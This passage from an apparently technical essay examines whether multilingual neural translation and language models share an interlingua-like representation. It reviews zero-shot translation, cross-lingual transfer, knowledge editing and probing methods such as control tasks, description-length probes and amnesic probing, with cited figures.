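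The annotation has three levels. IL0 is a tidied-up syntactic structure. IL1 replaces words with concepts from an ontology of 110,000 nodes, and replaces "subject" and "object" with roles such as agent and goal. Only IL2 is meant to be an interlingua. It would give "X bought a book from Y" and "Y sold a book to X" the same representation. Dorr, Passonneau and colleagues (2010), in *Interlingual annotation of parallel text corpora*, add that it does the same for paraphrases and non-literal language. In 2004, IL2 had not yet been exactly defined.

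Helmreich and colleagues also insist that no step may lose information and that the original language should remain recoverable in principle. This is the reverse of Hutchins and Somers's criterion. Levin, one of Helmreich's co-authors, had argued in 1996 that interlinguas don't need language-specific information.

Their first measure of success was agreement between annotators. They corrected it for chance with the kappa statistic,

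$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the proportion of cases in which annotators agree and $P_e$ the proportion to expect if they were guessing. They set $P_e$ to $1/(N+1)$ for a word with $N$ candidate concepts. If there are four candidates, $P_e$ is 0.2, and annotators who agree 60% of the time score $(0.6-0.2)/0.8 = 0.5$. This is a null baseline, and a lenient one. Annotators who share a habit of picking the first concept on the list will agree more often than that without having understood anything.

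The conditions under which agreement was measured matter more than the formula. According to PanLex's *How was inter-annotator agreement measured?*, ten annotators each worked on 72 texts, two translations of each of six articles from each of the six languages, and marked 1,268 of about 18,000 words. They were going from IL0 to IL1, which the project did not yet consider an interlingua. The texts were also all English translations, so agreement on them doesn't show whether a Korean sentence and its English translation would receive the same representation. PanLex's *Evaluation strategy* lists the language independence of the interlingua and the quality of translations made from it among the things the project did not evaluate. Agreement is still worth having, because if annotators can't agree on the representation of an English sentence, there is little point in asking whether the Korean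 original has the same one.

### Three tests

Although the dispute never produced a definition, it left three tests that a researcher can apply to a neural network.

The strict criterion can be tested by trying to identify the input language from the representation alone. For hidden states, this is usually done with a probe, and failure to beat chance counts in favour of neutrality. A representation can also pass by containing almost nothing, as Schank's EXPEL shows, or by being in English. Farwell's weaker notion of neutrality allows some trace of the source language if it makes no difference to generation. Testing this requires changing the trace and checking that the output stays the same.

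Wilks's complaint about dictionaries suggests looking for components specific to a pair of languages. In a rule-based system, a researcher could look for them in the files. In a neural network, a researcher can disable a component and see which translations get worse. An interlingual design should have components for reading Italian and components for writing Swahili, so disabling one should harm all translations from Italian or all translations into Swahili. If translation from Italian into Swahili collapses while Italian into French and French into Swahili are unharmed, the disabled component functions as a transfer module. CETA had a common syntax but still paired its languages word by word, which is a reason to run the test separately for vocabulary and for grammar.

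The remaining test is whether the representation contains enough information for the generator to work from it alone. This test can expose a pivot language. Network B's English loses the difference between "sei stanco" and "siete stanchi", which a French generator needs in order to choose between "tu es fatigué" and "vous êtes fatigués". Good test sentences therefore depend on a distinction that the source and target languages share and the suspected pivot lacks. In a transformer, the researcher also has to remove whatever lies outside the supposedly shared part of the hidden state, because later layers could otherwise use the missing information from there.

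Deleting information makes the source harder to identify, which helps in the test for traces, but it also makes the translation harder to generate, which hurts in the test for content. Keeping everything has the opposite effects. A researcher should therefore run both tests on the same part of the hidden state. Otherwise a small, uninformative part may pass the first test and the whole hidden state may pass the second, even though no part of the network would pass both.

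## What transfer between languages shows

The simplest evidence for a shared representation is behaviour. A researcher teaches a model some task in English, tests it in Italian, and finds that it can do the task there too. The usual conclusion is that the model represents the two languages in a common way. The argument has three premises:

- The model can do the task in Italian.
- It learned the task from English alone.
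- Lessons in English can't improve its Italian unless the two languages have a common representation.

A test score shows only that the model can do the task. Confirming that it learned the task from English alone would require checking its training data, and a large model is trained on more text than anyone can check. The last premise is about the inside of the network, so it helps to test that premise on the imagined networks.

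Suppose a researcher attaches a new classifier to a middle layer and trains it on English sentences to tell complaints from praise. In Network A, which keeps the two languages in separate blocks, the classifier learns nothing about the Italian block and can only guess on Italian sentences. This failure correctly indicates that the network has no shared representation, since the two languages have no direction in common.

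Suppose Network A is changed slightly so that each block separately computes whether the sentence is a complaint, and both blocks write the answer to the same extra coordinate. A classifier trained on English can read that coordinate and will work perfectly in Italian, although the two languages share only the answer. Transfer therefore shows that the languages have something in common at the point where the classifier reads, but the layers before that point may have nothing in common.

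Network B also passes, because it turns every Italian sentence into English before the classifier reads it. Passing therefore doesn't show whether a network uses an interlingua or a pivot language. Even Network C may pass, because the classifier will probably learn to give some weight to the common block, even though the network itself never uses it.

### Google's untrained language pairs

The best-known argument that transfer between languages is evidence of an interlingua comes from Google Translate. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained one network on several language pairs at once. Its encoder turns the source sentence into a sequence of vectors. Its decoder writes the translation piece by piece, using a weighted sum of those vectors, called the context vector, at each step. The input starts with an artificial token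 that specifies the target language, but it has no token for the source language. A user can therefore request translation between two languages that were never paired in training, which the paper calls zero-shot translation.

The paper measures quality with BLEU, a score that compares a translation with a human reference. Over a test set,

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\!\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}.$$

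Here $p_n$ is the proportion of $n$-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. The lengths of the reference and the output are $r$ and $c$, and the exponential lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference. If the reference is "The men near the table are tired" and the system writes "by" instead of "near", the four proportions are 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, and the score is about 49. BLEU measures agreement in wording, so a synonym can halve the score even when it preserves the meaning.

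For Portuguese into Spanish, Johnson and colleagues' scores were as follows.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Two separate networks, through English | 30.91 |
| One network trained on Portuguese to Spanish | 31.50 |
| Shared network trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | 21.62 |
| Shared network trained in both directions between English and each of the two | 24.75 |
| The same network after further training on some Portuguese–Spanish text | 31.77 |

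For less similar languages the gap was wider. Spanish into Japanese scored 9.14 directly and 18.00 through English.

It was surprising that zero-shot translation worked at all. The shared networks had no Portuguese-to-Spanish examples from which to learn a component for that pair, so they come closer than most systems to meeting Wilks's demand for translation without pair-specific parts. But a network with a true interlingua should encode Portuguese as well for translation into Spanish as for translation into English, and generate Spanish as well from Portuguese as from English. Direct translation should then be at least as good as translation through English, which can lose information at each of its two steps. Instead, it scored six to nine points lower.

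Johnson and colleagues take the improvement from 21.62 to 24.75 as a sign of an interlingua, since one would not expect training in the extra directions to help. But the network may have improved because it learned to use the language tag. With two training directions, Portuguese input always came with the English tag and English input with the Spanish tag, so the decoder could ignore the tag. With four directions, English input could go to either Spanish or Portuguese, so the network had to learn to use the tag. This would help zero-shot translation with or without an interlingua. Dabre, Chu and Kunchukuttan (2019), in *A Brief Survey of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, mention that zero-shot systems sometimes translate into the wrong language, which fits this explanation.

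The paper's other evidence is a set of plots. The researchers trained a network to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. They then took 74 sentences that existed in all three languages and had the network translate each version into the other two. They plotted the resulting 9,978 context vectors with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions so that near neighbours stay near. The points clustered by sentence. One cluster held every translation of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere, from all three source languages. Schuster, Johnson and Thorat call this "a sign of existence of an interlingua in the network" in Google's announcement, *Zero-Shot Translation with Google’s Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016).

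The clustering is a weak sign, because seventy-four unrelated sentences are easy to tell apart by topic, and a network that turned everything into English would produce the same clusters. The paper's plot for the network with only two training directions, which the announcement leaves out, is less tidy. Many of the vectors for Portuguese into Spanish, an untrained pair, lay in a large region away from the vectors for the trained pairs. The further a zero-shot translation's vectors lay from those of the same translation by a trained pair, the lower its BLEU score tended to be, with a correlation of −0.42. So whether the languages' vectors clustered together depended on the network.

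### Transfer without shared words

Multilingual BERT is a transformer trained to fill in masked words in the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Researchers usually test transfer by fine-tuning it on a task in English and evaluating it on the same task in another language. A common task is XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing gives 33% accuracy.

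An early explanation was that word pieces that occur in many languages, such as numbers and names, act as anchors that align the rest of each language. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) found in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* that transfer in recognising names did not depend much on shared word pieces. Multilingual BERT scored between 40% and 70% even for language pairs with almost no word pieces in common, while an English-only BERT scored near zero on languages in other scripts.

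Two groups then removed the overlap entirely. K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, made a "Fake-English" by shifting every character of English text to a different code, which preserves the grammar but prevents any word piece from matching one in another language. XNLI scores fell by 1.4 points for Spanish, 0.7 for Russian and 0.5 for Hindi. Scrambling the word order during pretraining lowered scores much more. With the heaviest scrambling, the Hindi score fell from 59.6 to 43.1. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, gave the two languages separate vocabularies, and XNLI accuracy fell by about one point. They also built something like Network A, in which each language had its own embeddings and its own weights in the lowest six of eight layers. XNLI accuracy fell to 51.6 for French,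 35.8 for Russian and 34.4 for Chinese. At least in these models, transfer seems to depend more on shared weights than on shared words.

Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, went further and trained the main network of a BERT on English alone. They then froze everything except the embeddings and learned a new set of embeddings from text in a second language. Next they tuned the model on an English task with the English embeddings, swapped in the new ones and tested it in the second language. Their best version averaged 70.0 on XNLI, against 71.1 for comparable models trained on both languages together. On XQuAD, a question-answering test, their best version averaged 66.8, against 67.0 for the jointly trained models, but it used small trainable layers added for the second language. Without those layers, the best average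 was 61.1.

They conclude that a monolingual model learns abstractions that carry over to other languages. This is reasonable, since new embeddings alone could not make an English network useful for Chinese if the languages had no structure in common. But the result weakens the argument from transfer. The body of this model is an English network, and training fitted the second language to it. If such a model scores almost as well as one trained on both languages, a researcher can't tell from the score which kind of model they have.

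The transfer was also uneven across tests. Artetxe and colleagues ran the procedure in the opposite direction, fitting English embeddings to models of other languages. On a test of word senses, the model first trained on Bulgarian scored 56.9, close to the 59.1 of a model trained on English. On subject–verb agreement, it scored 58.4, while the English model scored 86.5. A researcher who tested only word meaning would have missed the gap in agreement.

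More recent work has also reopened the question of whether transfer depends on shared vocabulary. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small bilingual models that predict the next token, as current language models do. XNLI accuracy in the second language was between 48% and 75% with the normal vocabulary overlap, and between 33% and 43%, close to guessing, with none. The earlier studies used models that fill in masked words, and also differed in training data and model size, so it isn't clear which difference explains the different results.

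In these experiments, transfer did not always track how well the model aligned words with similar meanings. In the models without overlap, transfer almost vanished, yet tokens with similar meanings in the two languages still had more similar hidden states than tokens with different meanings. Sharing only the tokens whose meanings differ most between the languages still improved transfer. For English and Arabic, it raised accuracy from 33% to 49%, even though the mismatched tokens in that model had more similar hidden states than the well-matched ones.

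The remaining premise concerns what the model learned from English alone. Web text contains translations, and a model may learn from them even if nobody intended it to. To test how much these matter, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models from scratch with and without the documents that mix languages, about 2% of the total. Removing them cut average BLEU from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the parallel documents, a seventh of those removed, raised it to 20.2. Scores on understanding and reasoning tasks, including XNLI, changed by at most 4%. Hidden translations are therefore a very good explanation for much of a language model's ability to translate, but not for transfer on XNLI.

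### The interlingua hypothesis

In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) revive Google's claim for large language models. They propose that a model translates by encoding the source sentence in features it also uses for ordinary text prediction, then generating the target sentence from them. They do not claim that models translate only this way. They test three predictions of the hypothesis.

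If a model has no machinery for particular pairs, its BLEU score on a pair should follow from how good it is at each language separately. For source language $S$ and target language $T$, with $l$ a measure of competence in one language, they fit

$$\text{BLEU}_{ST} = \beta_0 + \beta_S l_S + \beta_T l_T,$$

and then fit it again with an interaction term, $\beta_{ST}\, l_S l_T$. The table gives $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in BLEU that each equation accounts for, over 18 languages. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. MultiBLiMP tests whether it gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, and the margin is the average difference in log-probability. GlobalMMLU is a multiple-choice exam.

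| Measure of competence | Llama-3.1-8B | with interaction | Aya-23-8B | with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| MultiBLiMP accuracy | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| MultiBLiMP margin | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| GlobalMMLU accuracy | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.510 | 0.510 |

The interaction adds almost nothing and is never statistically significant. Brinton and colleagues also fit a model without the competence measures, using only one number for each language as a source and one for each language as a target. The sums of these numbers account for 93.2% of the variation for Llama and 87.9% for Aya.

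A system without an interlingua could also produce these high figures. If it had a separate but equally good transfer module for every language pair, the modules would add the same amount to every score. $\beta_0$ would absorb that amount, and the scores would look perfectly additive. The test can detect pair-specific mechanisms only if their quality varies from pair to pair, and $l_S l_T$ captures only one kind of variation. For example, a special advantage for Spanish and Portuguese would barely affect it.

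An interlingua also does not clearly predict additive scores. If reading Swahili preserves 80% of the content and writing Italian preserves 90% of what remains, the two fractions multiply, so one would expect an interaction between source and target languages.

The target language also accounts for most of the variation in scores. Average BLEU varies 9.3 times as much across target languages as across source languages for Llama, and 3.9 times as much for Aya. Combined with the $R^2$ values, these ratios imply that for Llama the target accounts for roughly 84% of all variation, the source for 9%, and pair-specific effects and noise for the remaining 7%. For Aya the figures are about 70%, 18% and 12%. The remainder is small compared with the target effect, but it is at least two-thirds as large as the source effect, and the source language clearly matters.

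Brinton and colleagues suggest that models may find it easier to understand a language than to write it, but allow that the imbalance may be an artefact of BLEU. BLEU counts exact matches, and a language with many forms of each word offers fewer of them, whatever system does the translating. Google's separate single-pair networks, which shared nothing, scored 19.75 from English into Korean and 38.40 from English into Portuguese, though the texts may not have been equally hard. The argument needs a null baseline, obtained by fitting the same equations to a full set of separately trained bilingual systems. If those also gave an $R^2$ near 0.9, a value that high would not be evidence of an interlingua.

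GlobalMMLU's success as a predictor has a similar problem, because the exam score may simply be a good proxy for the amount of training data. Brinton and colleagues observe that the subject scores largely follow how much text exists in each language. A language with a lot of text on the web probably also has a lot of translated text, which Shao and colleagues found to be crucial for translation.

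#### Attention heads

The second prediction is that the same components serve many language pairs, as well as monolingual tasks. To find the attention heads that matter for translation, Brinton and colleagues compare the probability of a correct translation after the right source sentence with its probability after a wrong one. They then use a fast approximation to activation patching to estimate how much of the difference passes through each head. They do this for all 56 translation directions among eight languages.

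Three controls guard against counting heads that only copy text or help make it fluent. In one, the model has to repeat the source sentence. In the other two, neither source sentence matches the output; one of these controls uses different languages for source and output, and the other uses the same language. The ten strongest heads in Llama had 5.2 times as large an effect in translation as in the mismatched control across languages, and those in Aya had 4.3 times as large an effect. Most of the top heads ranked highly in all 56 translation directions, and their effects nearly always had the same sign.

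This is good evidence that the two models use the same heads for many pairs, but they could share these components without sharing directions. The analysis also concentrates on heads that matter for most pairs. A transfer module would be a head that matters for only one pair, so finding it would require looking for exceptions.

There is some evidence that translation heads also help with exam questions in a single language, but very little that they help with grammar. For each target language, the researchers disabled the ten heads that most favoured correct translations, replacing their outputs with averages. BLEU fell about twice as much as when they disabled ten random heads in the same layers, and scores on GlobalMMLU's exam questions also fell more than with random heads. On MultiBLiMP, which tests grammar, the margin fell by 0.092 for Llama, compared with 0.069 with random heads, and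 by 0.026 for Aya, compared with 0.045. Brinton and colleagues emphasize that the margin fell in all eight languages, but in both models it also fell in seven of the eight with random heads.

#### Monolingual tuning

If a model translates using features it also uses for other tasks, then making it better at one language should improve its translation even without example translations. Brinton and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B and TinyAya-3B on 100 million tokens. One version was trained on unaligned text, 80% of it in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German. The other was trained on Xhosa–English sentence pairs.

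From Xhosa into English, Llama rose from 16.84 to 24.81 BLEU with unaligned text and to 24.88 with sentence pairs, so unaligned text gave 99% of the gain. TinyAya rose from 23.46 to 26.64 and 27.80, so unaligned text gave 73%. Scores were much lower from English into Xhosa, so the 99% is a result about reading Xhosa. In that direction, Llama went from 1.39 to 2.49 with unaligned text and to 4.25 with sentence pairs. TinyAya did slightly better with unaligned text, but reached only 4.00.

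Part of the gain may also come from further training itself, whatever the language. When the researchers tuned Llama on German text by the same general method, its Xhosa-to-English score rose to 19.13, a gain more than a quarter as large as the one from Xhosa text.

The remaining effect is still large, and it counts against the idea that every improvement in translation needs new parallel text. But Llama could already translate some Xhosa before the tuning, and translations in its pretraining data may have built the connection that the new text then strengthened. Brinton and colleagues make no claim about how that connection arose. A network that used English as a pivot would benefit in the same way, since translating Xhosa into English is the only step it would need for this task.

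### Facts in several languages

If a model gives the same birthplace for someone in English and in Russian, it may have stored the fact once, or it may have learned it separately from text in each language. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, distinguish these cases by editing the model. They pick a fact the model gets right in one language, adjust the weights until the model gives a particular false answer in that language, and then ask the same question in another. If both languages draw on one stored fact, the false answer should appear in both.

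They compare two figures for each pair of languages. Consistency is the proportion of facts the model gets right in the first language that it also gets right in the second. Sharing is the proportion of successful edits in the first language that also produce the false answer in the second. For BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, consistency averaged 36% between languages with different scripts, while sharing averaged only 8.4%. Mistral, a mainly English model, had the highest averages between languages with the same script, with 54.7% consistency and 37.6% sharing.

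Many facts also did not transfer between languages. On average, the models could answer 42.5% of the questions in at least one of 13 languages, but only 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical one.

So agreement between languages is poor evidence that they share stored facts, but it is harder to show that the facts are stored separately. Ifergan and colleagues warn that their editing methods mostly change the middle layers, and that there may be several ways to change an answer, which spread to other languages differently. An edit might leave a shared fact in place and add an exception that applies only to questions in English. Three editing methods gave closely correlated results (0.87), which is reassuring, but all three might add exceptions of this kind.

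Spelling could also explain why edits spread within a script. Alan Turing's name is the same string in English and Italian but not in Russian, so an edit tied to that string would carry over to Italian even if the model had no shared representation of him. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, had already found that consistency between two languages correlates more strongly with their vocabulary overlap than with how closely they are related, and suspected that facts spread mainly through shared word embeddings. Researchers could test this explanation by editing facts about places whose names differ between English and Italian, such as Florence and Firenze, and seeing whether those edits spread as well as the others.

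## What probes of hidden states show

Fine-tuning on English changes a model, so a good Italian score afterwards doesn't show what its hidden states were like before. A researcher can avoid this problem by freezing the model and training only a probe on its hidden states.

A linear probe for $k$ labels computes

$$p(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, $A$ is a matrix with one row per label and $b$ holds one constant per label. The softmax turns the $k$ scores into probabilities. With only two labels, such as singular and plural, the probe simply checks whether $w \cdot h$ exceeds a threshold, where $w$ is the difference between the two rows of $A$.

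Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, train their probes in a typical way. They run sentences through the frozen model, store each word's hidden state with its label, and adjust $A$ and $b$ by gradient descent to make the correct labels more probable. They halve the learning rate whenever a pass through the data fails to improve the loss on held-out sentences, and stop after four such passes in a row. They then measure the probe's accuracy on sentences outside the training set.

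### Training in one language and testing in another

To test for sharing, the researcher trains $A$ and $b$ on English hidden states and applies them unchanged to Italian ones. Training a separate probe for each language would give much weaker evidence, because each probe would fit whatever direction carries the property in its own language. In the imagined Network A, which keeps the two languages in separate blocks, both probes would classify perfectly.

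A probe trained on English sentences has, on average, chance accuracy on Network A's Italian sentences. A single run can still score well above or below chance, because training never adjusts the probe's weights for the Italian block, which keep their random starting values. Training the probe several times from different starting values is therefore worthwhile.

A probe can also fail when the two languages do share a direction. In an earlier example, English singulars and plurals were at −5 and +5 along one direction, and Italian ones were at +15 and +25. A probe trained on English would classify every Italian subject as plural and get 50% accuracy. Researchers can catch this by also reporting the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen plural scores higher than a randomly chosen singular, which would be 100% in both languages here.

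Network C can pass the test because of its common block, even though no later layer uses that block. Passing the test is therefore evidence that a network has a shared direction, but not that the network uses it.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe might score well without finding any grammar in the hidden states. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can identify a word from its hidden state could memorise a tag for each word.

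To measure this, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that it keeps in every context, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real task and with the same frequencies. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them, so they define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives their figures for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model.

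| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it memorises so well that its score is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6) than one on the first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

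Testing a probe in another language removes much of the worry that it has only memorised a tag for each word, since a tag memorised for "dog" doesn't help with the Italian "cane". But the memorised tag may carry over if the model gives the two words similar hidden states. A suitable control would give each English word and its Italian translation the same random tag, train the probe on English and test it on Italian. If the random tags transferred well, similar hidden states for translated words might be enough to explain why the real tags transfer.

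Researchers still use control tasks, for instance with part-of-speech probes in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Probes might exploit a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one of the controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. On average, the real probes had a higher AUROC than that control, by 0.26 in a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and by 0.28 in a slightly larger Llama 3.1 model.

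*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Low selectivity is weaker evidence that it doesn't. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through a prompt scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it seem the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper explains that the representation may already contain information about the random tags. A hidden state that identifies a word also determines that word's random tag.

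### The effort of extraction

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces probe accuracy with the fewest bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the same hidden states but not the labels.

In their online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any model. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe's predictions to shorten the message for the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If there are $K$ possible labels and Alice sends the data in portions $D_1, \dots, D_S$, the first of which has $n_1$ items, the total length in bits is

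$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \, \sum_{m \in D_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)},$$

where $q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $j-1$ portions gives to the correct label $y_m$ of the hidden state $h_m$. If a few examples reveal the pattern, the message is short. If the probe has to memorise each word, it is long.

On ELMo's word vectors, before any context is added, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real grammatical tags and 96.3% on random ones. Judged by accuracy, the vectors seem to encode the random tags better than the real ones. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Another method, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave 163 and 267 kilobits. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times, while code length ranked them correctly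 every time.

Voita and Titov do not test across languages, but their measure could be used to do so, and it would give a graded result instead of a pass or a fail. Alice and Bob could start with a probe already trained on English when encoding the Italian labels, and the researcher could count how many bits this saves. It would save none in Network A. If the languages share a direction but not a threshold, a few Italian labels would be enough to correct the threshold, and most of the bits would be saved.

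### The information-theoretic objection

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that the usual question about probes has a trivial answer.

1. The information that hidden states $R$ carry about a property $T$ is their mutual information, $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$, the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$.
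2. No two words in context get exactly the same vector. There are only countably many sentences but a continuum of vectors, so a coincidence is extremely unlikely.
3. The vectors of a sentence $S$ therefore determine the sentence, and some function $g$ turns them back into it.
4. Processing data can't add information, so $I(T;S) \ge I(T;R) \ge I(T;g(R)) = I(T;S)$.
5. The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. The hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does.

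A perfect probe would therefore teach us only about the language, not the network. Pimentel and colleagues also see no difference between a probe learning the task and finding the answer in the representation. They recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, and question penalising probes for memorising, since memorising is part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages. BERT's hidden states gave a higher estimate of information about parts of speech in only five. In most of the others, the estimated gain was negative, although in theory the true gain cannot be negative. They attribute this to limited training data and conclude that researchers should define and measure how easily information can be extracted. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*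 (2021) does this with a version of mutual information for a learner with finite data. Under that definition, processing can increase the information.

The theorem is a weaker objection to claims of sharing, because mutual information stays the same under any reversible recoding. Rotating every Italian hidden state and leaving the English ones alone would preserve all the information, but a probe trained on English could then fail on Italian. Testing that probe on Italian checks whether both languages use the same code, which the theorem doesn't address.

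We can nearly always tell what language a sentence is in from its wording, so if the hidden states determine the sentence, they nearly always determine its language too. Only a part of the hidden states that has lost some of the source wording could be strictly language-neutral.

### Information that the network does not use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe on one of these networks detected tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, both scores fell to about 63%.

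They also built an artificial task using strings of letters and inserted an irrelevant letter into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the letter well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Spare capacity may therefore be enough to preserve useless information, which makes Network C's unread block fairly plausible.

A researcher can test whether a network uses the information a probe finds by deleting that information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) train a linear probe and remove the directions it reads from every hidden state. They then train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They did this at the last layer of an English BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. Before the removal, its accuracy was about 94%.

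| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Information about where phrases start is easy to decode, but removing it did not harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so part of speech clearly matters. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and random removal was almost as destructive. When they supplied the deleted labels again and retrained the output layer, word prediction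 recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had also removed other information.

Testing sharing in this way is already a causal intervention, because a researcher would delete directions found in English and look for damage in Italian.

### Grammar across languages

Two early studies used probes to look for shared grammar in multilingual BERT. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) looked for sentence structure in 11 languages. For words $i$ and $j$ with hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$, their probe learns a matrix $B$ such that $\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$ approximates the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. In "The men near the table are tired", "men" is one step from "tired" and "table" is two, although "table" is closer to "tired"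 in the sentence. The score is the percentage of the tree's links that the probe places correctly.

| Training data for the probe | Average score |
|---|---|
| The test language | 76.8 |
| The ten other languages together | 70.4 |
| The best single other language | 68.5 |
| The test language, with BERT's attention layers untrained | 52.9 |

A probe trained on one language and applied to another keeps most of the gain over the untrained network, but how much it keeps varies by language. For Chinese, the best probe trained on another language scored 51.1, compared with 66.3 for a probe trained on Chinese and 44.2 for linking each word to the next. The researchers chose the best other language after seeing the results, which inflates the transfer scores.

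Chi and colleagues conclude that the model stores the languages' syntax in overlapping subspaces. But their probe measures only distances, so it would work equally well if the French vectors were a rotated copy of the English ones within the subspace. It therefore doesn't test whether a subject lies in the same direction from its verb in both languages. Their evidence for that is a t-SNE plot in which English and French word pairs with the same grammatical relation cluster together. The clustering is encouraging, especially since the probe was trained without the names of the relations, but the plot doesn't measure direction.

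*Deep Subjecthood* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues, 2021) trained small nonlinear classifiers to tell the subjects of transitive verbs from their objects in 24 languages. At layer 10, accuracy averaged 82.6% across all pairs of training and test languages. When the training and test languages were the same, most classifiers exceeded 90% at their best layers.

They then tested the classifiers on subjects of verbs without an object, such as "the lawyer" in "The lawyer laughed", which were absent from training. English treats these like other subjects, while Basque gives them the same case as objects. Hindi and Urdu partly follow the Basque pattern. Classifiers trained on any of these three languages were more likely than others to label such nouns as objects, even in other languages. Papadimitriou and colleagues argue that no classifier, however powerful, could have learned this from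 its training sentences alone. This seems right, although the evidence for the pattern comes from only three languages, two of them closely related.

However, the languages may share a direction for "the one who acts" rather than for grammatical subjects, which would explain much of the transfer. The classifiers were more likely to label a noun as a subject if it referred to something animate, and they did not clearly classify passive subjects, like "the lawyer" in "The lawyer was chased by a cat", either way. Sentences with an inanimate subject and an animate object, such as "The news upset the lawyer", would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

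### Recovering the language

Under the strict criterion from the interlingua dispute, nobody should be able to recover the source language. A probe for language identity tests this. In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) trained such a probe on the averaged hidden states of Wikipedia sentences in 73 languages. For multilingual BERT, the probe identified the language correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing. Differences in topic between Wikipedias may have helped the probe, so parallel sentences would make a cleaner test.

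Results are similar for more recent models. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) reports that in two small Qwen and Llama models, a single coordinate of the last layer separates two languages with 96–100% accuracy. This coordinate is the first principal component, the direction along which the hidden states vary most.

A probe's high accuracy at identifying the input language is not evidence against shared directions or interchangeable values. A model that answers in the language of its input needs information about that language in its hidden state, so the hidden state can't be strictly language-neutral. The probe is more informative when applied only to the part of the hidden state claimed to be neutral.

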